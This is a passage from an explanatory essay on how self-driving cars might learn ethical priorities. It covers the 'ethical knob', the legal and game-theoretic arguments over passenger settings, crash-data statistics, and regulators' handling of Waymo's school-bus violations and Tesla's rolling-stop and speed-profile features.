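Three positions are enough only when it is certain who will die. For uncertain outcomes, Contissa and colleagues replace them with a continuous scale, the passenger weight w of the earlier worked example. The number of people also matters. With w at 0.6, the car in that example swerves to spare one pedestrian. With four people in the car and two in the road, the weighted risks become 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 for swerving and 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 for going straight, so the car goes straight. If the four are a parent and three children, the car would swerve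 for the same two pedestrians once the children have been dropped off, even though the knob setting hasn't changed.

Contissa and colleagues count it as an advantage that passengers can adjust the knob to their circumstances, for instance when they have a child on board. But this makes the settings harder to learn from. If a father chooses 0.9 on the school run and 0.5 on the way to work, his values haven't changed between trips, and an average of 0.7 would be wrong for both. A learning system would at least need to know who was in the car, which raises a privacy problem.

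Even the "impartial" setting does not specify whether the car should minimise expected deaths or the risk to whoever is worst off. Suppose that going straight would kill a pedestrian with probability 0.9, while swerving would kill each of three passers-by with probability 0.6. Going straight minimises expected deaths (0.9 against 1.8). Under a rule that Derek Leben derived from Rawls in 2017, however, the car should swerve, because that minimises the risk to whoever is worst off. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Someone who did not know which of the four people they would be would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car went straight and a 45% chance if it swerved. Whichever rule is better, even a million "impartial" settings would not show which one the public prefers.

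### Who answers for the setting?

Much of the case for the knob is legal. A human driver who kills a pedestrian to save their own life can often plead necessity. The details vary by country, but generally the danger must be present, serious, unavoidable and not of the driver's making, and the response must be proportionate. A programmer who makes the same choice in an office is not in danger, so it is doubtful whether the defence applies. Contissa and colleagues believe no jurisdiction would accept a car that its manufacturer had programmed to kill several people to save one.

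The knob gives the choice back to someone whose life is at stake, so the defence may apply again. The defence would protect the passenger only from criminal liability, so the passenger might still have to pay compensation, and an insurer could reasonably charge more for an egoist setting.

The defence of necessity requires a present danger, but people would set the knob when nothing was threatening them. Contissa and colleagues reply that the passenger has anticipated the danger. But they also accept that by choosing in advance, the passenger loses another excuse available to drivers, the distinction between killing someone and failing to prevent a death. It is not clear why a court should treat the setting as a response to an emergency when considering necessity, but as a decision made beforehand when considering this other excuse.

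The defence would not cover every setting either. If going straight is certain to kill a pedestrian, the car still goes straight whenever swerving would give the passenger a risk of death greater than (1 − w)/w. At w = 0.6, this limit is about 67%. At 0.95 it is about 5%, so the car would kill the pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10% risk. At 0.99 it would do so to avoid a 2% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would tolerate such choices, and leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness is acceptable. A country could also use the formula to set a maximum. If it required passengers to accept a risk of up to 25% to avoid certainly killing somebody else, the knob would have to stop at 0.8. A manufacturer whose knob went further would share liability for the result.

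### What people approve of and what they would ride in

The settings passengers choose may not match what they consider right, so a manufacturer could be misled by treating them as an ongoing opinion poll. The best-known evidence comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), published in *Science* in 2016. When asked how cars could most morally be programmed, participants favoured cars that would kill their own passenger for the greater good. But they preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers, and most seemed to disapprove of a law requiring cars to sacrifice them.

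These answers concern three different things: what is right, what people want for themselves and what the state may impose. A person can hold all three views without contradiction, just as someone can admire people who give away half their income, keep their own and oppose a law requiring the donation. A knob records only what people want for themselves. The human raters in Mbrice and colleagues' experiment, who rewarded self-sacrifice, judged which action was more ethically appropriate and had no reason to imagine themselves as passengers. A car could therefore learn very different weights from people's ratings than from the same people's knob settings.

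The gap may be narrower in ordinary driving. Krügel, of the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, reports a representative survey in Germany in which participants judged driving manoeuvres that involved risk instead of certain death. They were willing to accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the social dilemma may lessen under risk. This is plausible, because someone who would never buy a car that might deliberately kill them could still accept an extra one-in-a-million risk to give cyclists more room. Settings for everyday lane position might then be better evidence of people's moral views than settings for emergencies. But the survey measured only what people said, and they faced no actual risk when they answered.

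### The prisoner's dilemma

In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that personal settings would lead to an outcome society does not want. They defend a mandatory setting that minimises the risk of harm to people in traffic, even though the car would sometimes sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of people.

The argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Suppose that two people each own a car and each sometimes crosses the road in front of the other's. When both cars minimise total harm, each person has a yearly risk of death of 10 in a million. Switching one's own car to the protective setting lowers one's own risk by 4 and raises the other person's by 9. These invented figures give the following risks for the first person:

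| First person's car | Other car minimises harm | Other car protects its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises harm | 10 | 19 |
| Protects its passenger | 6 | 15 |

The first person is safer with the protective setting whatever the other person does (6 instead of 10, or 15 instead of 19). The same is true for the other person, so both choose it and end up at 15, although each would have preferred 10. A mandatory setting gets them to 10 and assures each that the other will not take advantage.

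A manufacturer that learned from passengers' settings by counting each one as a vote would find unanimous support for protective cars, even if everyone preferred the alternative. More data would not correct the error, because each passenger would still be reporting the best response to everybody else's setting. It would be better to ask which setting all cars should have, including one's own, and to settle that through a survey or a legislature.

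The argument depends on people facing risk both inside and outside these cars. Someone who rides everywhere and hardly ever walks might gain 4 from their own protective setting and lose only 2 from other people's. The mandate would make them worse off, because their risk would be 10 under it and 8 if everyone were selfish. Someone who never rides in such a car gets only the added danger from other people's protective settings. The mandate would help the second person at the expense of the first, so it needs a justification based on fairness or on the total number of deaths.

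Jason Millar made the autonomy-based case for personal settings in 2015. Technology can act as a moral proxy by carrying out a moral choice on somebody's behalf. Millar thinks that users, not designers, should remain responsible for such choices, and that designers should make reasonable efforts to build in options that let users choose.

This appeal to autonomy is a weak defence of the whole scale, since autonomy usually covers risks that people take themselves, not those they impose on strangers. It is a much stronger defence of the altruist half of the knob. An adult travelling alone who wants the car to protect a pedestrian first is giving up only their own safety, and it is hard to see why a regulator should forbid that. A mandatory rule could therefore cap the passenger's weight at 0.5 and let passengers choose a lower one, at least when they travel alone.

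A more practical objection to the mandate is that people may refuse to buy the cars. Contissa and colleagues take this seriously, since self-driving cars may be much safer than human drivers. If driving oneself carried a risk of 30 in a million in the example above, even a fleet of selfish cars, with a risk of 15 in a million, would be better than impartial cars that nobody bought. It is uncertain whether buyers would refuse, because the 2015 surveys asked about cars that were not yet on sale. If manufacturers chose the settings instead, Contissa and colleagues expect competition to push them towards protecting passengers, who choose what to buy or rent, while pedestrians have no part in the sale.

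Geisslinger and colleagues accept that individuals may want their trajectory planner to have different ethical priorities, but they want its weights and the maximum acceptable risk to come from a consensus among all road users. That standard rules out any method that learns only from passengers, however many there are.

### Changing the price of selfishness

If settings respond to incentives, changing the incentives should change the settings. Contissa and colleagues explored this in a simulation described in a later set of slides. The simulation is based on the public goods game, a standard experiment in economics. Each player secretly decides how many tokens to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor greater than one but smaller than the number of players, then divides the result equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing.

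With four players and a factor of two, a player who contributes one token gets half a token back. If all four contribute ten tokens, each receives 20. But a player who keeps their ten while the others contribute ends up with 25, their own ten plus a quarter of the doubled pot of 60. The temptation to keep tokens grows with the size of the group, because each player gets back a smaller share of what they contribute.

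In the simulation, the public good is road safety and the tokens stand for altruism. Each of 1,000 cars starts with its knob at a random position, and each accident sets one passenger against one pedestrian. In each of 1,000 steps, or "generations", the population goes through 1,000 accident scenarios and the cars' knobs move according to experience. The researchers varied the cost of individual choices, which could represent an insurance premium, a fine or a guilty conscience. At a low cost, the average car quickly became egoist. At a medium cost, the population converged more slowly, and at a fairly high cost it became altruistic.

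This is because, in the four-player example of the basic game, keeping a token instead of contributing it gains a player half a token, so a charge of more than half a token makes contributing the better choice. Near that point, the two choices earn almost the same and players have little reason to switch, which would explain the slow convergence at medium cost. The slides give no figures and the results are labelled preliminary, so they cannot show how large a real premium or fine would have to be.

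The simulated cars learned how heavily selfishness was penalized. The population that became altruistic did not have kinder passengers than the one that became egoist. If an insurer raised premiums for egoist settings and the average setting then fell from 0.8 to 0.6, a manufacturer might conclude that its customers' values had changed, even though only their premiums had changed. The result is useful to a government that has already decided how considerate cars should be and wants to encourage that, but it does not help anyone make that decision.

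### A knob that turns itself

Two of the knob's inventors later worked on a car that sets the knob automatically. *A genetic approach to the ethical knob* (Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) describes a car meant to find a trade-off between passengers' ethical preferences and social values by learning from collisions, which were simulated in the experiments. Andrea Loreggia, who also worked on the paper, has explained the method in lectures. The details below are second-hand, from two sets of student notes: *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (La Forgia and Orlandi, 2021) and *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*.

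A neural network now sets the knob's position, which represents the car's assessment of how much the lives inside and outside should count in the situation at hand. The network calculates the position from such things as the number of pedestrians, how badly the car might hurt them, how badly swerving might hurt the passengers, and the attitude the passenger has selected. Because the passenger's choice is now only one input, the others can outweigh it.

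To find good networks, the researchers use a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Create a population of networks with random parameters, each representing one car.
2. Put the cars through accident scenarios and give each a fitness score.
3. Build the next generation from the highest-scoring networks, usually by mixing their parameters and adding small random changes.
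4. Repeat until the scores stop improving.

Part of the score depends on how a car's action compares with the community's average. In their notes, La Forgia and Orlandi distinguish being a hero among heroes from being a hero among villains. If the average car would go straight and this one turns, putting its own passenger at risk, it is rewarded for doing more than average to reduce losses. If the average car would turn and this one goes straight, it is penalized.

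Suppose that under such a rule, going straight is worth 3 points because it protects the passenger, the reward for turning when others would not is 2, and the penalty for going straight when others would turn is 4. Where most cars go straight, going straight earns 3 and turning earns 2, so the community stays selfish. Where most cars turn, going straight earns 3 − 4 = −1 and turning earns 0, so the community stays altruistic. Two towns with the same passengers and accidents could therefore keep opposite priorities indefinitely because they started with different ones. Raising the reward for turning to 4 would remove the difference by making turning the better choice in both towns.

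In the comparison with the average, the community supplies only the baseline. The researchers decided that turning deserves the reward and going straight the penalty, so the car learns less about the community's values than the comparison suggests. They measured how often the networks chose the action with the highest payoff, and compared the number of victims with the numbers for cars that always minimised or always maximised deaths. The first measure can show that the search worked, but a network could score perfectly even if the payoff were badly chosen. The victim count is more informative because it does not depend on the rewards.

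When Loreggia lectured in 2021, the researchers still listed adapting the cars to society's preferences as future work, along with giving the cars a memory and testing them in SUMO, a traffic simulator. A genetic algorithm also has to try many bad networks to find good ones, so any real use would have to be a release update prepared in simulation.

A knob that adjusts itself also weakens the legal argument for having one, which is that passengers could plead necessity because they chose the setting. If a network selects 0.8 for someone who asked for 0.5, responsibility seems to return to the manufacturer, who was never in danger.

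### Takeovers, braking and ride ratings

Few people would want to put a number on the value of their own life, but a car could infer its occupants' priorities from what they already do. *CHARTOPOLIS* (2022), which describes a small-scale laboratory for studying autonomous vehicles, argues that differences in driving style partly reflect drivers' values and moral priorities. On this view, even a choice between a cautious and an assertive driving profile, such as Tesla offers, is some evidence of how a person would divide risk.

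A takeover is the most detailed signal. Suppose a car plans to pass a cyclist one metre away, and the driver takes the wheel and passes at a metre and a half. The software can record this as a choice of the wider path over the narrower one and fit a preference model to it, as it would with a survey answer. If the driver brakes, the software can likewise record a choice of the driver's speed over the car's. These choices have an advantage over survey answers because drivers make them in real traffic and bear some of the consequences.

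*CHARTOPOLIS* attributes driving style to values, motives, and other psychological traits and states, and a takeover can reflect any combination of these. The driver may give cyclists' safety more weight than the car's settings do. They may also think the car has not detected the cyclist, feel nervous that day, or have noticed a pothole.

It is particularly hard to tell a driver's values from their beliefs. One driver might think the chance of hitting a cyclist is 2 in a million and give the cyclist's life a weight of 1, while another thinks the chance is 1 in a million and gives the cyclist's life a weight of 2. Both arrive at the same weighted risk, so both take over at the same moment. If the car raises the cyclist's weight in response to the first driver, it treats a disagreement about facts as one about values. Showing the driver what the car had detected would help, as would briefly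 asking afterwards why they took over.

A single takeover may be weak evidence that a driver disagrees with the car's priorities. Suppose that 10% of drivers want cyclists to count for more and take over in 20% of close passes, while the other 90% are content with the weights but take over in 5% of passes for other reasons. Out of 1,000 passes, the first group produces 20 takeovers and the second produces 45, so only 31% of takeovers come from drivers who disagree. Among drivers who take over on two passes out of two, 64% disagree. But this assumes that the other reasons arise at random on each pass. A nervous driver is usually nervous on the next trip too, so a second takeover may be much weaker evidence of disagreement than this calculation suggests.

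The absence of a takeover is just as ambiguous, since a driver who does nothing may approve of the car's behaviour or may not be watching. The problem gets worse as cars become more capable, because they would produce fewer takeovers to learn from. With partial automation, the driver has to watch the road and be ready to intervene. At higher levels, the driver may be asleep, and a fully self-driving taxi need not have a steering wheel.

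Taxi passengers can still rate the ride, but a rating reduces a whole journey to one number. If a passenger gives four stars after a trip past thirty cyclists, the company cannot tell which pass, if any, the passenger disliked, and the missing star may be for a late pickup. Ratings also come only from people inside the car, so the company would have to ask cyclists separately what they thought. If a taxi moves closer to cyclists and further from trucks, its passengers are safer and probably feel more comfortable, so its ratings may improve while the cyclists' risk goes up. An engineer who tuned the car to maximise ratings could shift risk onto cyclists without intending to change a moral weight.

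## What can accident data teach, and what can it not?

Unlike ride ratings, crash records include the people a car hits. If a fleet starts driving closer to cyclists, the extra injuries will appear in the records over enough miles. Crash data are therefore a useful check on how cars distribute risk among road users. But they are a poor source of moral weights, because injury counts don't show how much one person's injury should matter compared with another's.

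### Better forecasts, same weight

In the worked example, with the passenger's weight at 0.6, the car swerves if the pedestrian's probability of death is above 0.75 and goes straight if it is lower. Suppose engineers estimate this probability from ten similar collisions, in which nine pedestrians died. The estimate is 0.9 and the car swerves. The engineers then get records of ten more collisions, in which five pedestrians died. The estimate falls to 14/20, or 0.7, and the car goes straight.

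The passenger's weight is still 0.6. The new records would look the same whether the right weight was 0.5 or 0.9, so more collision data would not help anyone choose between those weights.

Even the forecast will be wrong if the records are incomplete, and collisions that hurt nobody often go unreported. If the first ten records left out five collisions that the pedestrian survived, the true figure was 9 deaths in 15, or 0.6, and with that figure the car would have gone straight from the start. Someone also has to decide what to count. Records can show how often a collision at 20 mph breaks a leg and how often it kills, but a cost function that covers both also requires a judgment about how many broken legs are as bad as one death.

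### The statistical trolley problem

In a classic trolley problem, a single decision determines who dies. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) consider a statistical version in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. As with the car between the truck and the cyclist, a small driving habit hardly changes anyone's risk on one trip, but over a whole fleet it shifts injuries from one group to another.

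The numbers can be large. In the United States, 7,522 pedestrians died in traffic in 2022, according to figures that Li and Okhrin cite. A habit that raised this by 1% across all cars would kill about 75 more people a year, and an investigator who examined any one of those deaths might find nothing unusual about the car's behaviour. Only the totals would reveal the habit, and only if they listed each group of road users separately. Suppose that human drivers and two self-driving fleets cover the same distance with these invented results:

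| Injuries | Passengers | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Fleet A | 40 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Fleet B | 10 | 10 | 55 | 75 |

A German ethics code that Bonnefon and colleagues cite would allow automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. Both fleets pass that test, and Fleet B does slightly better, although it injures more cyclists than human drivers do. Two people can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about which fleet is better, because someone who cares only about total harm should prefer Fleet B, while someone who thinks cyclists shouldn't face more danger to make other people safer should prefer Fleet A.

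### Correcting unequal risk

An expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 would reject Fleet B. It wanted every category of road user to be at least as safe around self-driving cars as around conventional ones, however good the average. It also wanted to go further and use crash statistics to correct inequalities that already exist. The proposal works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers compare each group's share of deaths and injuries with its share of road use.
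2. If a group suffers disproportionately, policymakers require manufacturers to show how their cars will reduce its risk.
3. Manufacturers adjust the cars, for example to slow down near cyclists and give them more room.
4. Total harm to any other group must not rise above its current level.

The group added that cars must be able to detect the people concerned reliably, and that the public should debate such measures first.

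It argues that this would not value cyclists' safety more highly, because the policy only corrects an inequality that human driving helped to create. That may be a good reason for the policy, but the car still has to trade one person's risk against another's. In the example of the truck and the cyclist, moving towards the truck makes the two people's risks equal but raises their sum from 7 to 8 in a million, so somebody has to decide whether equality justifies the extra one in a million.

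Crash data could guide how heavily a car's planner weighs equality, but only after someone has chosen a numerical target. If a city decided that cyclists should suffer at most twice as many injuries per hour as people in cars, engineers could raise the planner's equality weight until injury rates met the target. The multiplier in Li and Okhrin's training method works similarly, rising while risk is above a set limit.

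Choosing the target also means choosing how to measure road use. In another example with invented figures, a city has 1,000,000 car users and 200,000 cyclists. In a year, the car users make 800 million trips of 8 miles at 25 mph and suffer 320 serious injuries. The cyclists make 20 million trips of 2 miles at 10 mph and suffer 40 serious injuries.

| Baseline | Car users | Cyclists | Cyclists' rate compared with car users' |
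|---|---|---|---|
| Per 10,000 people | 3.2 | 2 | 0.6 times |
| Per million trips | 0.4 | 2 | 5 times |
| Per million hours | 1.25 | 10 | 8 times |
| Per million miles | 0.05 | 1 | 20 times |

Cyclists are at much higher risk than car users per mile but at lower risk per person, so a policy that gives more protection to those at higher risk would favour cyclists by the first measure and people in cars by the second. The expert group's example used risk per hour of road use. This seems fairer than risk per mile, which makes any slow form of travel look dangerous, and risk per person, which makes cycling look safe because most cyclists ride seldom. But all these rates include injuries that no change to a car's software could have prevented, such as those from a cyclist falling on ice. Injuries per encounter between a car and a cyclist would be more useful for adjusting the software. Police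 records do not count encounters, but a fleet's sensors could.

### How many crashes it takes

Suppose engineers change a weight and want to know whether a type of crash has become 20% rarer. They count crashes over equal distances before and after the change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (known as 80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, they need roughly this many expected crashes in the first period:

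n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 − r) / r²

Here r is the fall they want to detect, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a 20% fall (r = 0.2), n is about 350, so they expect 350 crashes before the change and 280 after it, a difference of 70. Chance alone makes the difference between two such counts vary by about 25, so 70 is just large enough to detect reliably. Detecting a 10% fall would take about 1,490 crashes before the change, and detecting a 50% fall would take about 47.

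If this type of crash happens once per million miles, cars must drive 350 million miles in each period to record 350 crashes. Deaths are far rarer, at about 1.26 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2023, so recording 350 deaths would take 28 billion miles in each period.

Waymo's robotaxis were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator. At that rate, driving 350 million miles would take more than three years, and 28 billion would take about 270 years. To detect the change in deaths, a fleet driving ten times as much would still need 27 years for the first period and another 27 for the second.

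The software would not stay the same for that long. Waymo released one version of its driverless software on 20 August 2025 and began replacing it on 5 November, 11 weeks later. A fleet driving two million miles a week would cover about 22 million miles in that time and have about 22 crashes of a type that happens once per million miles. Pooling data from several versions would give more crashes, but the resulting rate would be an average across different software.

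This is a serious problem for the European expert group's standard, which applies separately to each new model and each update. The group accepted that conclusive injury and death rates might take decades to collect. Even if a regulator required every update to meet the standard, it could not tell from crash counts alone whether last month's update did.

Large differences are much easier to detect. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying when the recall was announced in December 2025 that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The company repeated the figure in January 2026. By the formula above, detecting a difference that large requires only about ten expected crashes, so a fleet with Waymo's mileage could plausibly establish it.

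The claim comes from the company itself, and its value depends on whether the human drivers in the comparison used similar streets in similar conditions. It also gives no figures for cyclists or passengers. The reduction for cyclists could be larger than the twelvefold reduction for pedestrians, or much smaller, so the claim doesn't show how the cars distribute the remaining risk among these groups.

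### Near misses and simulation

Since crashes are rare, engineers also count near misses. A common measure is time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 10 metres behind a cyclist and travelling 5 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Engineers pick a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and count anything below it as a near miss. If a fleet has 100 near misses for every crash, counting them cuts the miles it needs in each period from 350 million to 3.5 million, a distance Waymo was covering in less than two weeks.

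Near misses can stand in for crashes only if they keep turning into crashes at the same rate. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 near misses and 1% of them end in a crash, for a total of 10 crashes. After an update, near misses fall to 800, but 1.5% of them end in a crash because the cars now brake later, so crashes rise to 12.

The choice of measure can also hide the trade-off in question. A car that overtakes a cyclist with half a metre to spare is not on a collision course, so the time to collision is infinite, however frightening the pass. Engineers would also have to record the sideways distance. If the car never detects the cyclist, its own log will contain no near miss.

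Simulation lets engineers replay a dangerous moment as often as they like, including with a different driver. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

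This is useful evidence about braking, but the comparison puts the human "in this same situation", so it appears to take the car's approach speed as given. Approach speed matters a great deal because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Braking hard enough to slow a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop a car travelling at 15 mph within the same distance. On this rough calculation, driving 2 mph slower might have prevented the collision.

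NHTSA (2026) noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby during school drop-off, all of which were reasons to slow down. Its investigation covers how the cars are meant to behave around schools, which simulated braking cannot settle. Choosing how fast to drive past a school also means choosing how much of the passengers' time to give up for the children's safety.

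Simulations used for training have other biases. Li and Okhrin's method replays high-risk moments more often than they occur in traffic. That helps the software learn from rare events, but a crash rate calculated from this mixture would be too high. Their simulated car also predicts pedestrians' and cyclists' movements from the paths they actually took in the recordings, with random noise added. A real car has no such information about a child hidden behind an SUV, so the simulation may exaggerate how well the car can protect her.

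### Waymo and the school buses

In American states such as Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. In Atlanta on 22 September, one pulled out of a side street and drove around the front of a bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

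NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. A long-standing feature keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The 20 August release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

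A simple cost function shows how this can happen. Suppose the penalty for passing a stopped school bus is 2, and the penalty for waiting is 5 times the probability that the car is blocking the bus. At a probability of 0.1, the penalty for waiting is 0.5, so the car waits. If a new prediction method wrongly raises the probability to 0.8, the penalty for waiting rises to 4 and the car passes the bus, although neither weight has changed. Waymo reported the same pattern, though its software may not calculate penalties this way.

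Engineers identified the problem in October while looking into a rise in such incidents. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule. The fix reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

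Waymo's fix corrected an error, though it resembles a change of values. The new software no longer puts clearing the way for other vehicles above staying stopped for a school bus. The law already gave priority to staying stopped, and Waymo never claimed otherwise. The error was partly in the forecast and partly in an order of priorities that failed as soon as the forecast was wrong. The cars did not learn the new order from experience; engineers used the incidents to locate the problem and then wrote a software update.

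The violations continued. On 20 November, the Austin school district complained of five since Waymo's letter of 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests, but recorded more violations afterwards. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists incidents on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, well after every car had received the update.

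These numbers are too small to show whether the fix helped. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka noted that the district's letter counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. The total had reached 24 by mid-January, so there were 19 violations in about 13 weeks of school and five in roughly the next five weeks. At the earlier rate, about seven would have been likely in the second period, and chance alone would have produced five or fewer about a quarter of the time. A growing fleet could also have hidden a real improvement per mile.

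The defect described in the recall report may not have been the only cause. Waymo linked only 12 citations to that defect, fewer than Austin alone had recorded. Blad reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, a count that begins before the release Waymo blamed.

The incident of 12 January had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. The car stopped for the bus and asked a human assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Giving children a higher weight would not have prevented this, because the car acted on false information about the bus.

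On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

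Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Peña had earlier said he was confident that the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers often break the law that requires them to stop for school buses. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and Waymo received only 24 of the more than 7,000 citations the Austin district had issued, or about 0.3%. To judge that figure, one would need to know what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus belonged to Waymo.

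An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Waymo's 24 citations in five months could involve few repeat offenders if each car counts as a driver, but they all belong to one repeat offender if the driver is the software the cars share.

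## How would a car follow a change in social norms?

Human drivers in Austin received thousands of citations for passing stopped school buses, although probably few of them would defend doing it. What people do in traffic, what they think people ought to do and what the law requires often differ. Engineers who want a car to keep up with social norms have to decide which of the three it should follow.

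### Three answers at one stop sign

Many American drivers slow down at a stop sign but roll through without stopping, a habit nicknamed the "California stop". Where most drivers do this, it is a descriptive norm. The injunctive norm depends on what people find acceptable, and probably fewer people would defend the habit than have it. Stumpf (2022) notes in *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* that most American states require a full stop.

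Suppose that 60% of drivers in a town roll through an empty junction where the law requires them to stop, and 30% of residents approve. A car that copied the majority of drivers would roll through, while a car that followed majority opinion would stop. If approval later rose to 55%, both cars would roll through, though the law would still require them to stop.

People may also hold themselves and machines to different standards. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, quotes Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident who rolls through stop signs "only if it's safe". She doesn't want to sit behind a Waymo that makes a full stop on an empty street, yet she doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge the risk. She is only one person, but her answer suggests that a survey about human drivers could mislead a company about how its cars should behave.

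### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla once built the habit into its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the company introduced this "rolling stop" function in a software release on 20 October 2020. Stumpf gives the date as October 2021 but cites the same report, so his date seems to be a mistake.

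The car could pass through a junction at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping first if it met all of these conditions:

- The driver had enabled the function in the FSD profile settings.
- The junction was an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
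- It could see well enough as it approached.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise the car came to a complete stop. Drivers chose the behaviour by selecting a profile, and Stumpf reports that both the "Average" and "Assertive" profiles carried a warning that the car might perform rolling stops.

The conditions amount to a detailed version of "only if it's safe", but they protect a cyclist only if the car detects her. If the sensors miss her, the car meets the condition and rolls through without stopping. A compulsory stop protects her even then, because the car stops whether or not it has seen anybody.

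Tesla discussed the rolling-stop function with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable it. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and the update that removed the function was due to start reaching them in early February. Tesla's notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, describes the recall as proactive, although the company made the decision the day after its second meeting with the regulator.

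Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the function. NHTSA did not wait for any to occur. In its letter acknowledging the recall, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), it says only that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash. The lack of known crashes or injuries is weak evidence that the function was safe, because Tesla did not report how many rolling stops its cars had made.

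Neither the recall report nor the notice to owners explains why Tesla added the function or gives any sign that the cars learned it from other drivers. They describe a rule with a fixed speed and fixed conditions. Such a rule would have stayed the same even if every human driver had begun stopping properly.

### Speed profiles

Tesla's current software depends more on how people drive. *Article 39*, Tesla's case for exemptions from European rules on driver assistance, describes a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Somebody has to decide which driving is good enough to use as training data, and that decision includes a judgment about how people ought to drive.

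Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, says the car sets its speed using the driver's selected profile, navigation data, posted limits, the speed of nearby vehicles and "historical data from other Tesla vehicles". The last two inputs approximate a descriptive norm. Tesla does not say how it weights each input or how quickly old data lose influence.

Of the five profiles, Sloth drives under the speed limit, Chill keeps to slower lanes, and Standard matches the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max does both even more. In effect, drivers can choose whether the car obeys the law, follows local habit or drives more aggressively than local drivers do.

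Tesla added the Sloth and Mad Max driving profiles in October 2025. According to the release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. Drivers had used the scroll wheel to set an exact margin over the speed limit, but the same update made the wheel switch between profiles instead. In Larry's World's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, a reviewer objects that this change removed a safety feature and says that only Sloth stays within the limit.

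EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) reports that within a day of the mode's release, people had posted videos of cars driving more than 15 mph over the limit and rolling through stop signs. The headline overstates the regulator's response. NHTSA said it was gathering information from Tesla and that the human driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

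Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a formal investigation of FSD, covering about 2.88 million vehicles, but the investigation concerns violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which contains its detailed questions to the company, does not mention speed profiles.

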